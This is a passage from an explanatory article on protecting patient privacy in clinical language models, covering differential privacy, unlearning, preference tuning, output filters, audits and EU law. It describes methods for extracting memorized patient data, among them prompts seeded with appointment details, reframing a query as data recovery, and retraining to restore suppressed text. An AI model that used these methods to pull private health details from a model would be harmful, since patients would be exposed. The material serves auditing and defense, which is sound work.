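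A developer has to add more noise to hide a patient's influence than to hide a single note's, because a collection has fewer patients than notes. In the family-practice collection, each patient would be about 14 times as likely as a single note to be included in a batch of a given size.

User-wise DP-SGD worked best when the software joined all of a person's texts and drew a random passage from them in each step. This exposes the model to more varied text than a fixed selection of *k* records does. Hospitals could do the same with a patient's notes, but only if they can reliably link them to the patient, including across departments and changes of name.

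Even patient-level privacy covers only the records that the hospital files under the patient. Suppose a note in the records of Marta's sister says, "Sister Marta has HIV." Removing Marta's own records would leave that line in the training data. The sister's guarantee limits what the model can learn from her notes, but if the diagnosis appears in both women's records, the group rule applies with *k* = 2. Patient-level protection at ε = 2 then becomes ε = 4 for the shared fact. For an attack to detect whether the fact was in the training data, the highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% rises from 0.74% to 5.5%. Treating the whole family as one unit would bring it back to 0.74%, but the hospital would need to know who is related to whom and add still more noise.

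### Diagnostic coding at three privacy budgets

Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, compared three private training methods on the task of assigning diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. They used 44,778 training notes from MIMIC-III and the 50 most frequent codes. Each method produced a classifier with one billion weights:

- **Direct training:** The researchers fine-tuned the classifier on the real notes with DP-SGD.
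- **Synthetic notes:** They used DP-SGD to train a generator with three billion weights to write a note from a list of codes. They then trained the classifier on 44,778 generated notes, with those codes as the correct answers.
- **Distillation:** They spent half the privacy budget on a generator and half on a "teacher," a classifier with three billion weights. The teacher scored each generated note for all 50 codes, and a smaller "student" learned to reproduce the scores.

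The last two methods train their classifiers without using any real notes, so the classifiers have the same privacy guarantees as the larger models, by the post-processing property of differential privacy. The table gives micro-F1, which combines precision and recall over all code assignments, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 | 5–10 hours |
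| Synthetic notes | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 | 14–15 hours |
| Distillation | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 | 38–49 hours |

Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, with no privacy guarantee, scored 0.521 after three hours of training. The best private model reached 63% of that score. The gap was smaller for some common diagnoses. For coronary atherosclerosis, distillation at ε = 6 scored 0.67, compared with 0.78 without privacy.

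Dufour and Duncan attribute the success of distillation to the larger teacher, which tolerates noise better, and to its scores, which carry more information than yes-or-no answers. The results at ε = 6 fit the point about size, since the teacher scored 0.321 with a budget of only 3, while the smaller classifier scored 0.304 when trained directly with the full budget. At ε = 2, the teacher and the generator each had a budget of 1, too little for either to learn much, and direct training did better.

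The researchers attribute the failure of the synthetic notes to text that doesn't capture the clinical content of real summaries. This can't be the whole explanation, because the distilled student also trained on generated notes, from a generator with half the privacy budget. Wrong labels are another likely cause. If the researchers ask for a note about heart failure and the generator writes one that doesn't mention it, the synthetic-note classifier trains on a wrong label. Distillation avoids this mismatch because the teacher scores the text that the generator actually produced.

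Privacy may account for only part of the gap between 0.521 and the private scores. The researchers used a different optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) for private training, and the memory of a single graphics card limited their batch sizes. Private training benefits from very large batches, and those for *VaultGemma* averaged about 518,000 sequences. The researchers also cut every note to its first 512 tokens, about 17% of the average summary. They ran each method only once, and repeated runs might change the ranking of direct training and distillation, whose scores were close.

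### Patients with several admissions

Dufour and Duncan split the notes into training, validation and test sets by hospital admission and state that this keeps each patient in a single set. The split guarantees this only for patients with one admission. If a woman was admitted in March and again in June, her March summary could be in the training set and her June summary in the test set.

If a patient has one summary in the training set and another in the test set, her chronic conditions would probably appear in both, so a model that memorized the first might score better on the second. This could inflate the scores, especially for the model trained without differential privacy, which can memorize more. The overlap could also make it harder to tell which notes were used in training, because some test notes would closely resemble training notes from the same patient.

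The privacy guarantee is also weaker for patients with several summaries. The researchers clip the gradient of each note separately, so the stated ε applies to individual notes rather than patients. To fix both problems, a developer would have to keep all of a patient's notes in the same set and clip their combined gradient.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Dufour and Duncan also attacked their models by training a simple classifier to recognize training notes. The classifier used five numbers calculated from a model's output on each note, such as the loss and the highest confidence. Its AUROC was between 0.485 and 0.512 for the models trained with differential privacy, which is essentially chance, and 0.565 for the model trained without it.

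The researchers conclude that the private models are strongly protected in practice. But the attack, which used no reference or shadow models, barely worked on the unprotected model, so it could not have revealed much difference. The results also did not vary with ε. The researchers take this as a sign that adding noise matters more than exactly how much is added, but an attack too weak to detect leakage at any ε would produce the same pattern.

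A weak attack can make a model seem more private than it is. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a general model, on chat dialogues using LoRA without differential privacy. An attack that used the original Pythia as its reference had an AUROC of 0.51, which would suggest that the model leaked nothing. A stronger attack, with a shadow model fine-tuned on other dialogues from the same collection, had an AUROC of 0.86. With differential privacy at ε = 8, the weaker attack averaged 0.51 and the stronger one 0.73 across four fine-tuning methods and two datasets unlike Pythia's original training data.

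The stronger attack's scores also need caution, because some reached an AUROC of 0.80 at ε = 0.1, where the theoretical limit is about 0.525. Either the attack detected something other than the influence of single records, or the guarantee did not hold as stated. The members and non-members might have differed in some other way, related texts might have ended up in the training data together, or the shadow model might have trained on some of the non-members. Marek and colleagues recommend budgets below 0.1, but these scores are poor evidence for such a strict limit. They more strongly suggest that whether a model looks safe can depend on the choice of attack.

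*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (Du, Liu and Cao, 2025) used attacks that clearly worked on unprotected models. Against a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the membership attack had an AUROC of 0.978 after full fine-tuning without DP. With DP, the AUROC fell to about 0.58 for all four fine-tuning methods tested. Lowering ε further made little difference, and the researchers suggest current attacks may be too weak to test private models properly. Even so, a drop from 0.978 is much better evidence of protection than a drop from 0.565.

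They also planted about 90 copies of a sentence containing a secret code in the training data, making up 0.25% of the examples. Without differential privacy, models trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning could reproduce the code. DP-SGD made it much harder to recover, even at ε = 50. A guarantee of ε = 50 for each copy provides no meaningful protection for a secret repeated 90 times, so the noise protected the code more in practice than the theory guarantees.

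Note-level privacy may therefore hide much of what a hospital's notes repeat about Marta, even though its mathematical guarantee does not cover this. But the planted code is only a rough substitute for a patient's history. Repeating the appointment-details attack of Ronaghi and colleagues on models trained with note-level privacy and on models trained with patient-level privacy would test this directly.

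### Full-length synthetic notes

If private synthetic notes were good enough, a hospital could share them with anyone, and researchers could train any number of models on them with no further privacy loss. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (Wu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) introduces Term2Note, a more elaborate generator that writes full-length discharge notes.

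Term2Note divides each real note into up to six sections and extracts the medical terms from each. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model with a DP guarantee on about 122,000 notes from MIMIC-IV to write a section from its terms and the sections before it. More than half the notes in a large sample contained a medical term that appeared in no other note, so the terms themselves could identify a patient. An optional step therefore adds noise to a numerical representation of the terms, from which another model produces a similar list. Term2Note then generates several versions of each note and keeps the one to which a medical language model assigns the highest probability.

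To test the synthetic notes, the researchers trained a classifier on them to assign 20 broad groups of diagnoses to real notes. Its micro-F1 was 0.523 at ε = 8 and 0.519 at ε = 2, compared with 0.570 for a classifier trained on real notes. Assigning 20 broad groups is easier than assigning 50 specific codes, so these scores are not directly comparable with the 0.222 from Dufour and Duncan's synthetic notes. The whole test used only 204 notes, and the classifier trained on real notes learned from about 163 of them. It would have scored higher with a larger training set. Scores also did not fall steadily as privacy became stricter. The score at ε = 5 was 0.548, higher than the 0.492 without differential privacy, so small differences between budgets probably mean little.

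To test privacy, the researchers inserted five invented sets of personal details into the training notes, 100 times each. Three of the five sets appeared in the synthetic notes produced without DP, and none appeared in those produced at ε = 8.

Clinical accuracy was a bigger problem. Two physicians each reviewed 20 synthetic notes for errors. One found no clinical problem in 45% of them. The other reported mistakes such as calling omeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, an antibiotic. Such errors may do little harm in training data for a classifier that assigns broad diagnosis groups, but a model that learns to write notes could repeat them. Wu and colleagues also state that their guarantee covers notes but not patients.

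### Facts that private training does not learn

Clipping and noise suppress rare medical facts in the same way that they suppress a patient's private details. If accurate models have to memorize rare cases, as Feldman argues, some of the resulting loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Better algorithms can reduce the loss on common patterns, but they can't learn a fact that appears in only one patient's data while hiding that patient's influence on the model.

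In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how many times a fact must be repeated for a private model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per epoch. At ε = 13 or below, it did not learn even these, despite seeing each one 900 times in total. These thresholds come from a small model and a few artificial facts, so they may be quite different for clinical notes.

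A model that fails to learn a fact may write something false in its place. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a general model with six billion weights, on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles about topics in them. Another model then checked the claims against the originals. For topics in artificial intelligence that were mostly new to GPT-J, the original articles supported this share of its claims:

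| Model | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% |

Fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not measurably improve accuracy on these topics, although the training loss fell. The model may have learned the style of the articles without their facts. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably degrade GPT-J's existing knowledge.

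These results suggest that private fine-tuning suits tasks that depend on common patterns, such as finding drug names in notes. It is a poor way to teach a model about rare diseases, and developers could more safely use textbooks and published guidelines for that. If a model drafts notes, the hospital also has to check that its fluent output is factually correct, because lower loss does not guarantee accuracy.

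### What the guarantee leaves open

DP-SGD protects only the data a model is trained on with it. If a hospital continues a model's pretraining on identifiable notes without DP-SGD and then fine-tunes it privately for a specific task, the guarantee does not cover the earlier notes. In Marek and colleagues' tests, Pythia models often still reproduced more than 460 memorized passages from their original training data after private fine-tuning. The lowest count, about 430, came at ε = 0.1 with prefix tuning, which trains added input vectors and leaves the original weights unchanged. The Google paper *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

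"VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model" describes a model trained with DP-SGD from the start of pretraining. When given 50-token prefixes from about a million training samples, the finished model never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, whereas all the earlier Gemma models in the comparison reproduced some. But it answered only 11% of the questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40% for a Gemma model of similar size trained without DP. A hospital does not need a privately pretrained base model to protect its own patients if the base model was not trained on their notes, but it does need to use DP in every later stage that trains on those notes.

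Differential privacy also does not prevent a model from learning patterns that many patients share, since no single patient's records contribute much to such a pattern. If most of Dr. Okafor's patients have HIV, even a model trained with strong patient-level privacy can learn this. It may predict HIV for any patient when the prompt names Dr. Okafor, even if that patient's notes were not in the training data. Removing doctors' names before training would make that inference harder, but neither this nor differential privacy would stop a model from inferring HIV from a prescription for Biktarvy, an HIV drug.

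## Unlearning, preference tuning and other methods without a formal guarantee

A hospital that uses differential privacy to protect patients has to apply it in every stage that trains on their notes, and the added noise reduces the model's accuracy. Other methods train a model to write fewer identifiers, either during fine-tuning or afterwards. They usually need less computation, but they provide no guaranteed limit like ε, so the only evidence that they work is how the model behaves under attack.

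### Three ways to discourage one name

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives "Lindqvist" a probability of 60% after "Patient: Marta". For simplicity, treat the surname as one token.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the model from scratch. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, do this by self-distillation, in which a model learns from an altered copy of its own predictions. Their method, UnDial, takes the model's score for every possible next token and subtracts a fixed amount γ from the score of the token to forget. If that token had probability *p*, its new probability is

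$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{-\gamma}}{1-p+p\,e^{-\gamma}}$$

The other tokens share what it lost. With γ = 5, the invented example becomes:

| Next word after "Patient: Marta" | Before | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist | 60% | 1% |
| Larsson | 10% | 25% |
| Nilsson | 5% | 12% |
| Everything else | 25% | 62% |

The software then trains the model to reproduce the target probabilities. Because the target is fixed, training can end when the model matches it. An older method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on "Lindqvist", and the loss can keep rising until the model writes nonsense. When Dong and colleagues applied gradient ascent at full strength to a small general model, its output was almost entirely repetition. UnDial avoided this repetition, but at a strength that removed about nine-tenths of the extractable text, a score comparing the model's writing with human writing fell from 0.72 to 0.45.

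The developer chooses γ, and the method does not tie it to the probability that a model trained without Marta's notes would give her surname. That probability might be 0.01%, whereas the target is 1% at γ = 5 and 0.007% at γ = 10.

Szep and colleagues also applied the same idea during fine-tuning, as a penalty on identifier tokens. Training alternates between ordinary steps, which teach the model to write Marta's follow-up plan from the rest of her note, and penalty steps, which lower the probability of "Lindqvist" after "Patient: Marta".

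Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. For Marta's note, the prompt *x* could end at "Patient:". The preferred text *m* would be "[NAME], born [DATE]" and the rejected text *u* "Marta Lindqvist, born 2 June 1981". The loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(m\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(u\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

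where π is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before DPO, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A small β lets the model drift further from the frozen copy. Szep and colleagues had to lower β from the usual 0.1 to 0.01 before the model masked identifiers reliably.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it falls by the same amount whether the masked text becomes 40 times as probable and the real text stays where it was, or the masked text becomes 20 times as probable and the real text half as probable. A model can therefore learn to prefer the placeholder while keeping the link between "Marta" and "Lindqvist". An attacker who types "Patient: Marta" has already supplied a name where the placeholder would appear.

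DPO also trains on the identifiers it is meant to hide, because they make up the rejected texts. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) warns that such preference pairs can be open to membership inference. It attributes DPO's greater vulnerability, compared with the older method PPO, to the fact that DPO trains the final model directly on the pairs and PPO does not.

### The Munich comparison across several runs

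Szep and colleagues compared these methods with differential privacy (DP) on the Munich discharge letters, testing with the names of patients and other people. With the one-billion-weight Llama, they ran ordinary fine-tuning, UnDial and DPO with five random seeds each, and private training at ε = 6 with three. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for the name counts, except for the untuned model, which has a single result. "Any name" is the cross-memorization count, which includes guesses.

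| Training | Task score | Regular attack, any name | Enhanced attack, correct name | Enhanced attack, any name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.523 | 1,940 | 25 | 9,638 |
| Ordinary | 0.719 | 1,562 ± 1,073 | 46 ± 26 | 9,835 ± 2,813 |
| DP | 0.701 | 327 ± 149 | 27 ± 6 | 7,013 ± 2,670 |
| UnDial | 0.700 | 1,631 ± 656 | 29 ± 4 | 10,066 ± 2,248 |
| DPO | 0.721 | 1,343 ± 1,118 | 31 ± 6 | 6,930 ± 2,673 |

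In the regular attack, private training cut the any-name count from 1,562 to 327 and kept about 91% of ordinary fine-tuning's gain in task score. But the untuned model, which had never seen the letters, had a count of 1,940. Differential privacy can limit what a model learns from the letters but can't remove its prior ability to guess German surnames, so a count far below the untuned model's must partly reflect a change in what the model writes when prompted this way. Szep and colleagues noticed that the private models sometimes produced repetitive text under attack, which would lower the count without protecting patients.

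The researchers also point out that even the best method reduced correct names in the enhanced attack by only about 40%, from 46 to 27. But the untuned model got 25 names right, so private training removed most of the increase from ordinary fine-tuning. Most of that average increase came from a single unusual run, so there was little to remove in the first place.

Comparing runs that share a seed is more informative than comparing averages. DPO lowered the any-name count in all five pairs under both attacks, with reductions of between an eighth and nearly half under the enhanced attack. UnDial lowered it in three of five pairs, and private training in two of three. On this evidence, DPO has the most consistent, though modest, effect on the one-billion-parameter model, and it does not lower the task score.

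### Single runs and larger models

Szep and colleagues ran their remaining comparisons only once, so small differences in them mean little.

The identifier penalty failed by a margin too large to be noise. In the regular attack with greedy decoding, the model trained with the penalty produced 2,006 correct names, compared with 1 after ordinary fine-tuning. These included only 17 different names, which may belong to staff who appear in many letters. The researchers attribute the failure to the conflict between the two training goals. Another possibility is that a penalty on one name pushes the model toward other common ones, as the target for "Lindqvist" did with "Larsson". On synthetic financial documents, the penalty lowered the count slightly, from 3,601 to 3,297, so the failure may be specific to the letters or to that run.

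In the enhanced attack, the any-name count rose from 5,624 at ε = 6 to 17,405 at ε = 2, even though a stricter privacy budget should leave less to extract. This is one more sign that the count measures how freely a model writes plausible names.

The ranking of the defenses changed with model size. The first three columns of figures show correct names in the enhanced attack with greedy decoding, and the fourth shows correct names in the regular attack with 32 samples per prompt.

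| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B | 8B, repeated sampling | 8B, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 25 | 40 | 83 | 478 | 0.399 |
| Ordinary | 91 | 57 | 48 | 226 | 0.739 |
| DP | 30 | 23 | 50 | 264 | 0.715 |
| UnDial | 31 | 37 | 51 | 202 | 0.635 |
| DPO | 31 | 26 | 3 | 14 | 0.701 |

In the eight-billion-parameter model, DPO cut the number of correct names from 48 to 3, while training with differential privacy left 50. The untuned model produced 83, so there was no sign in this attack that fine-tuning had added any leakage for differential privacy to prevent. DPO discourages names whatever their source, including good guesses. After DPO, the model almost stopped writing names, producing only 43 from the dataset in the entire enhanced attack, compared with 8,379 for the untuned model. It also lost more of its task score than the privately trained model did.

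The type of attack matters for a similar reason. Repeated sampling, which also brings out less likely names, drew 82 correct names from the untuned one-billion-weight model, 71 after ordinary fine-tuning, 91 after private training, and 42 or 43 after DPO or UnDial. Private training appears to leave the model closer to its starting point, including its tendency to write names, while DPO and UnDial train directly against that tendency.

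The Munich pathology reports fit this explanation. Across all types of identifier, the any-match count was 265 for the untuned model, 130 after ordinary fine-tuning and 269 after private training. The private model also learned much less of the task, scoring 0.551 against 0.862 for the ordinarily fine-tuned model. With only about 2,000 training reports, the noise seems to have prevented most learning, both useful and harmful.

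Szep and colleagues also combined DPO with private training. The resulting model kept the private model's low any-name count in the regular attack, but under repeated sampling it produced 107 correct names, more than with either method alone.

### Erased or only suppressed

Ideally, an unlearned model behaves as if it had trained only on the remaining data. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and treats a model retrained from scratch as the gold standard. By that standard, a model that almost never writes names has overcorrected, because a retrained model would still write plausible ones.

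The Munich comparison cannot show whether UnDial erases the names it is used to unlearn, because Szep and colleagues had the model unlearn about 6,000 names from the letters and then tried to extract different ones. This is a realistic test for a hospital that has found only some of the identifiers in its data, but if a patient asks the hospital to delete her data, the test needs to target her own name.

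Unlearning one name can affect others. Chen and colleagues studied contact details in the Enron emails and found that forgetting spread between details whose gradients pointed in similar directions (a correlation of 0.73). Whether two people had emailed each other made no difference (a correlation of −0.04).

Changing the prompt can undo much of the effect. When Szep and colleagues presented the regular attack as a data recovery task, the any-name count of the one-billion-weight DPO model rose from 1,163 to 45,124, almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. As with the other models, most of these names are probably guesses, but the result shows that DPO's suppression of names depended on the prompt. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar weakness in tests on invented facts, where unlearning could appear to work or fail depending on the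 language of the question.

*AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearning could remove all of a patient's data from a model. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,820 de-identified notes from published case reports and on questions about them, then applied four unlearning methods, not including UnDial. When they targeted patients at random, two methods barely changed the model's answers about those patients. A third made the model repeat tokens, which ruined its answers about the other patients too. The fourth scored well on smaller deletions, but when the researchers deleted 5% of patients, the model's answers still contained as many of those patients' disease terms as they did with the methods that had failed.

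The researchers had also held back two questions per patient from training. The models could still answer some of these questions about patients they were supposed to have forgotten, and Davoudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning had affected particular questions rather than the underlying notes.

Deleting patients with the same disease worked better but lowered the model's scores on the remaining patients with that disease. With the two gentler methods, the score on the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 after the smallest deletion to 0.37 after the largest, while scores for patients with other diseases stayed at 0.90 or above. The largest deletion removed 83% of the cancer patients, which a hospital would rarely need to do. The questions tested recall of individual patients' details, so the drop does not directly measure how well the model would advise on a new case.

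### What returns after further training

If unlearning only suppresses content, later training may bring it back. Chen and colleagues tested 19 methods, including versions of DPO, and found that most of them mainly changed the last layers. Much of the private information remained in earlier layers, and fine-tuning could make the model produce it again. Their own method intervened in several layers, but about 30% of the targeted details could still return.

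In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the targeted questions to below 0.4, close to the 0.35 expected from guessing. After five epochs of training on similar but different material, accuracy rose back to about 0.5. Some of this may have been new learning rather than recovery, since accuracy on other questions also rose. To tell the two apart, researchers can give the same further training to a model that never had the content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) treats this comparison as the ideal. Harmless training data should not bring out the content in a model retrained without it, but tends to do so in an unlearned model.

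Studies disagree about how easily later training can restore unlearned content by accident. *SoK* (2025), a survey, concludes that small amounts of related but harmless training can do so. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), related material restored the content fully and unrelated material did not. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found that a suppressed secret stayed suppressed through unrelated training but came back almost at once when training included the secret itself. These results are compatible if restoration depends on how closely the new data resemble the unlearned data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies sentence structure as the cause. If this holds for clinical notes, a hospital that updates its model with new patients' notes could restore details about earlier patients, because all the notes follow the same template.

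In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) train a model so that its internal state before each targeted token carries as little information as possible about that token. They prove an upper limit on how much more often than guessing the model can predict the targeted text correctly, and they can calculate this limit for a finished model. Their method was the only one they tested that made deliberately planted training noise undetectable while keeping the model nearly as useful as before. But the limit applies to the model's current weights, so it would have to be recalculated after any further training. It also covers only exact tokens, so a model could still disclose Marta's diagnosis in other words.

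### Why suppression is riskier once the weights are public

An attacker who can only send prompts to a hospital's model has to overcome the suppression through those prompts, and the hospital can watch for suspicious queries or withdraw the model. An attacker who has the weights can train the model further, inspect its internal states and try as often as they like without the hospital knowing. They may still be able to extract a memorized patient history that the model no longer outputs in ordinary use.

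Restricting users to queries helps less if the service also lets customers fine-tune the model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) notes that many providers offer this, and warns of a serious security risk if customers can restore forgotten content by retraining an unlearned model on unrelated data, with no malicious intent. Preference tuning may be fragile in the same way. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning made six models worse at judging when sharing personal information was appropriate, while their scores on standard safety tests stayed high. That study concerned information the models received while in use, so it is only indirect evidence about memorized notes.

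A hospital also cannot recall copies of a model that others have downloaded, so unlearning Marta's notes in a new version does not change those copies. Even retraining from scratch without her notes may not be enough. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that access to both versions can reveal more about the deleted data than access to the old version alone.

### Output filters

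An output filter checks a model's text before the user sees it and blocks or masks what it recognizes as sensitive. It protects only a service that the hospital controls, because the model itself is unchanged and anyone with the weights can run it without the filter.

Most identifier filters work like de-identification software, and they can be good at finding names. Szep and colleagues used pattern rules and a language model to label identifiers in their letters. They found nearly every name, but the language model also flagged many words that were not identifiers. Filters still handle local terms poorly, such as the hospital abbreviations at Texas Children's.

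The harder problem is that a disclosure need not contain an identifier. These examples use Marta's invented note:

| Prompt | Output | Filter reacts? | New information about Marta? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a sample clinic note" | "Marta Lindqvist, HIV-positive" | Yes | Yes |
| Her appointment details | "Ms. Lindqvist reports a cough" | Yes | Very little |
| Her appointment details | "HIV-positive, stable on Biktarvy" | No | Yes |
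| Her appointment details | "Takes antiretroviral medication" | No | Yes |

The filter works well when someone who doesn't know a patient comes across the patient's name by chance. In the last two rows, however, the attacker supplies the name and the model only has to add the diagnosis. The most revealing attack in Ronaghi and colleagues' study works this way, with the patient's name and birth date already in the prompt.

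A hospital could instead block outputs that share long passages with its training notes. This would stop word-for-word copying, including the copying in the third row if the passage were long enough, but not the reworded disclosure in the fourth. It would also block much harmless standard wording, such as the review of systems.

Blocking every sensitive diagnosis that appears after a patient's name would catch both, but it would also make the model useless for much clinical work. Marta's doctor, for example, may need a summary that gives her name and her HIV status together. The filter receives the same words whether the person asking is her doctor or her former partner. To distinguish the two cases, the hospital would also have to check who was asking and whether the diagnosis came from a record that person was allowed to open.

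## Auditing, releasing and restricting access to clinical models

Before a hospital decides who may use a model, it needs to know what the model leaks and to whom. Its staff or a contractor can find out through an audit, in which they attack the model before outsiders can. Ronaghi and colleagues published the code for their attacks for other developers to run. They report that adapting it to a new model requires only a list of patterns for recognizing templated text in that model's training notes. The hospital also has to set some patients aside for comparison before training the model.

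### An audit, step by step

Before training, the hospital picks some patients at random and keeps all their notes out of the training data. Random selection makes these patients similar to the training patients even in ways that nobody recorded. But if the hospital holds out 3,000 patients and 1% of them have HIV, it has only about 30 patients with HIV to test. It can hold out a larger share of patients with rare diagnoses and match them to training patients on age, sex and number of notes.

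The auditor then lists who might attack the model and what they know. The levels of attacker knowledge in the family-practice study, from public facts to part of a note, are a good starting point, but the likely attackers differ between hospitals. If a hospital sends appointment reminders by text message, anyone who picks up a patient's phone can learn the date, doctor and clinic. If it gives masked notes to research partners, those partners have everything in the notes except the names.

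For every test patient, the auditor sends the model a prompt for each level of knowledge an attacker might have. Some prompts should copy the layout of the hospital's notes, since an insider would know it. Others should be plain questions, especially if the hospital has turned the model into a chat assistant. An attacker can sample hundreds of outputs per prompt, so the auditor should sample many too. If users will see the model's probabilities, the auditor should also compare those it assigns to different diagnoses.

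Auditors give the model the same prompts about patients whose notes were held out of training as about patients whose notes were included. The difference in exposure between the two groups shows how much of the exposure comes from training on the patients' own notes.

When assessing copied text, the auditor also needs to correct for templated wording, as in the family-practice study. But the auditor shouldn't discount a passage just because it is common, since a standard line can still record a diagnosis.

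Auditors should report results for the worst-affected groups as well as the average. Suppose an attack exposes 40 of 2,000 tested patients, or 2%, but 25 of the 40 are among the 50 who attend the HIV clinic. The auditor should report the clinic's 50% rate alongside the overall 2%.

The auditor also needs evidence that the attacks work, and can get it by running them on a copy of the model that the hospital has deliberately overtrained on a few hundred patients' records. If the attacks fail on that copy, their failure on the real model is only weak evidence that it doesn't leak patient data.

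The hospital has to repeat the audit after every further round of training, because new notes add data from new patients and can also bring back text that earlier training had suppressed.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the auditor attacks 1,200 randomly chosen training patients and exposes none of them. If the attack would work on a share *p* of all training patients, the chance of this result is about (1 − *p*)<sup>1200</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when

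$$p=1-0.05^{1/1200}\approx 0.25\%$$

The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the attack would expose no more than about 0.25% of its training patients, or about 67 people in a training set of 27,000.

| Randomly chosen patients tested, with no leaks | Highest rate at 95% confidence | People in a training set of 27,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 270 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | about 67 |
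| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 27 |

The calculation requires a random sample, so it would not apply to the study by Ronaghi and colleagues. They also generated 1,200 outputs at each level of knowledge, but they chose the patients by diagnosis.

Finding no leaks in a sample is much weaker evidence about small groups. If 1% of patients have HIV, a random sample of 1,200 includes about 12 of them. Finding no leaks among those 12 is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 22%, or nearly 60 of the 270 patients with HIV in the whole training set.

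The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every leak. If the reviewers, or the language model used to check the outputs, miss half the leaks, the limit doubles to 0.5%, or about 135 people.

A hospital has all the records, so it can avoid the sampling problem by testing the model on every patient. Generating one 1,000-token output for each of 27,000 patients at six levels of knowledge would produce about 160 million tokens, compared with the three billion or so that the family-practice model processed during training. Checking the outputs would take more effort than generating them, but software could find the ones that mention a sensitive diagnosis, and people could then review those.

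An audit's result covers only the attacks that the auditor tried. In its guidance on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, tells regulators that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

### Who can attack under each form of access

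Hallaj and colleagues describe three ways to share clinical data: open download, access for approved applicants, and access inside a secure system that the data can't leave. A hospital can share a model in the same three ways, or it can keep the weights and let people query the model.

| Access | Attacks that remain possible | Who could try them |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | All of them, with unlimited attempts; attackers can also bypass filters and retrain the model to restore suppressed text | Anyone, including a former partner who has Marta's appointment details |
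| Weights under a data-use agreement | The same attacks | Approved users, and anyone who gets a copy from them |
| Queries only | Prompts with appointment details or part of a note; membership inference, more easily if the service returns probabilities | Anyone with an account |
| Use inside a hospital's secure system | The same prompts, and attacks on the weights by those who maintain the model | Staff and approved researchers |

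A data-use agreement makes attacks riskier for the attacker but no harder to carry out. It also depends on every approved user keeping their copy safe. UK Biobank gives researchers access to health data from volunteers. Its oversight committee reported in June that a postgraduate researcher who was not registered on an approved project had used a colleague's credentials, exported data and offered it for sale online (UK Biobank, 2026). The committee believes that nobody bought it. Model weights would be just as easy to copy. At two bytes per weight, a model with nine billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

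If a hospital lets users query a model but doesn't release its weights, it can monitor the queries, hide the output probabilities and limit how many queries each user sends, which makes repeated sampling harder. But a query limit would do little against someone who wants to know about one person, because the appointment-details attack in the family-practice study used a single output per patient.

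Keeping the model inside the hospital excludes most outsiders, but not the people best equipped for that attack. A scheduling clerk sees the names, birth dates, visit dates and doctors of hundreds of patients, and may also know how the notes are laid out. The hospital's record software may stop the clerk from opening Marta's notes, but a model trained on them could still reveal her HIV status. Her own doctor would learn nothing new from the model because doctors can already open their patients' records.

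The hospital therefore needs to treat access to the model as a form of access to the notes. The safest policy would be to limit the model to people who are allowed to read every training note, but in a large hospital that could exclude nearly everyone. Another option is to prevent users from writing their own prompts. A billing tool, for example, could take a note that the user is already allowed to open and return only diagnosis codes.

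### When EU law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. If a model trained on patients' notes is anonymous, a hospital can share it without the GDPR's restrictions. In 2024, the Irish privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether models trained on personal data always count as anonymous.

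The board's answer was no. Its opinion explains that weights can retain information about people even though they look nothing like the original records. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data can never be anonymous. For any other model, regulators have to decide case by case, using two conditions:

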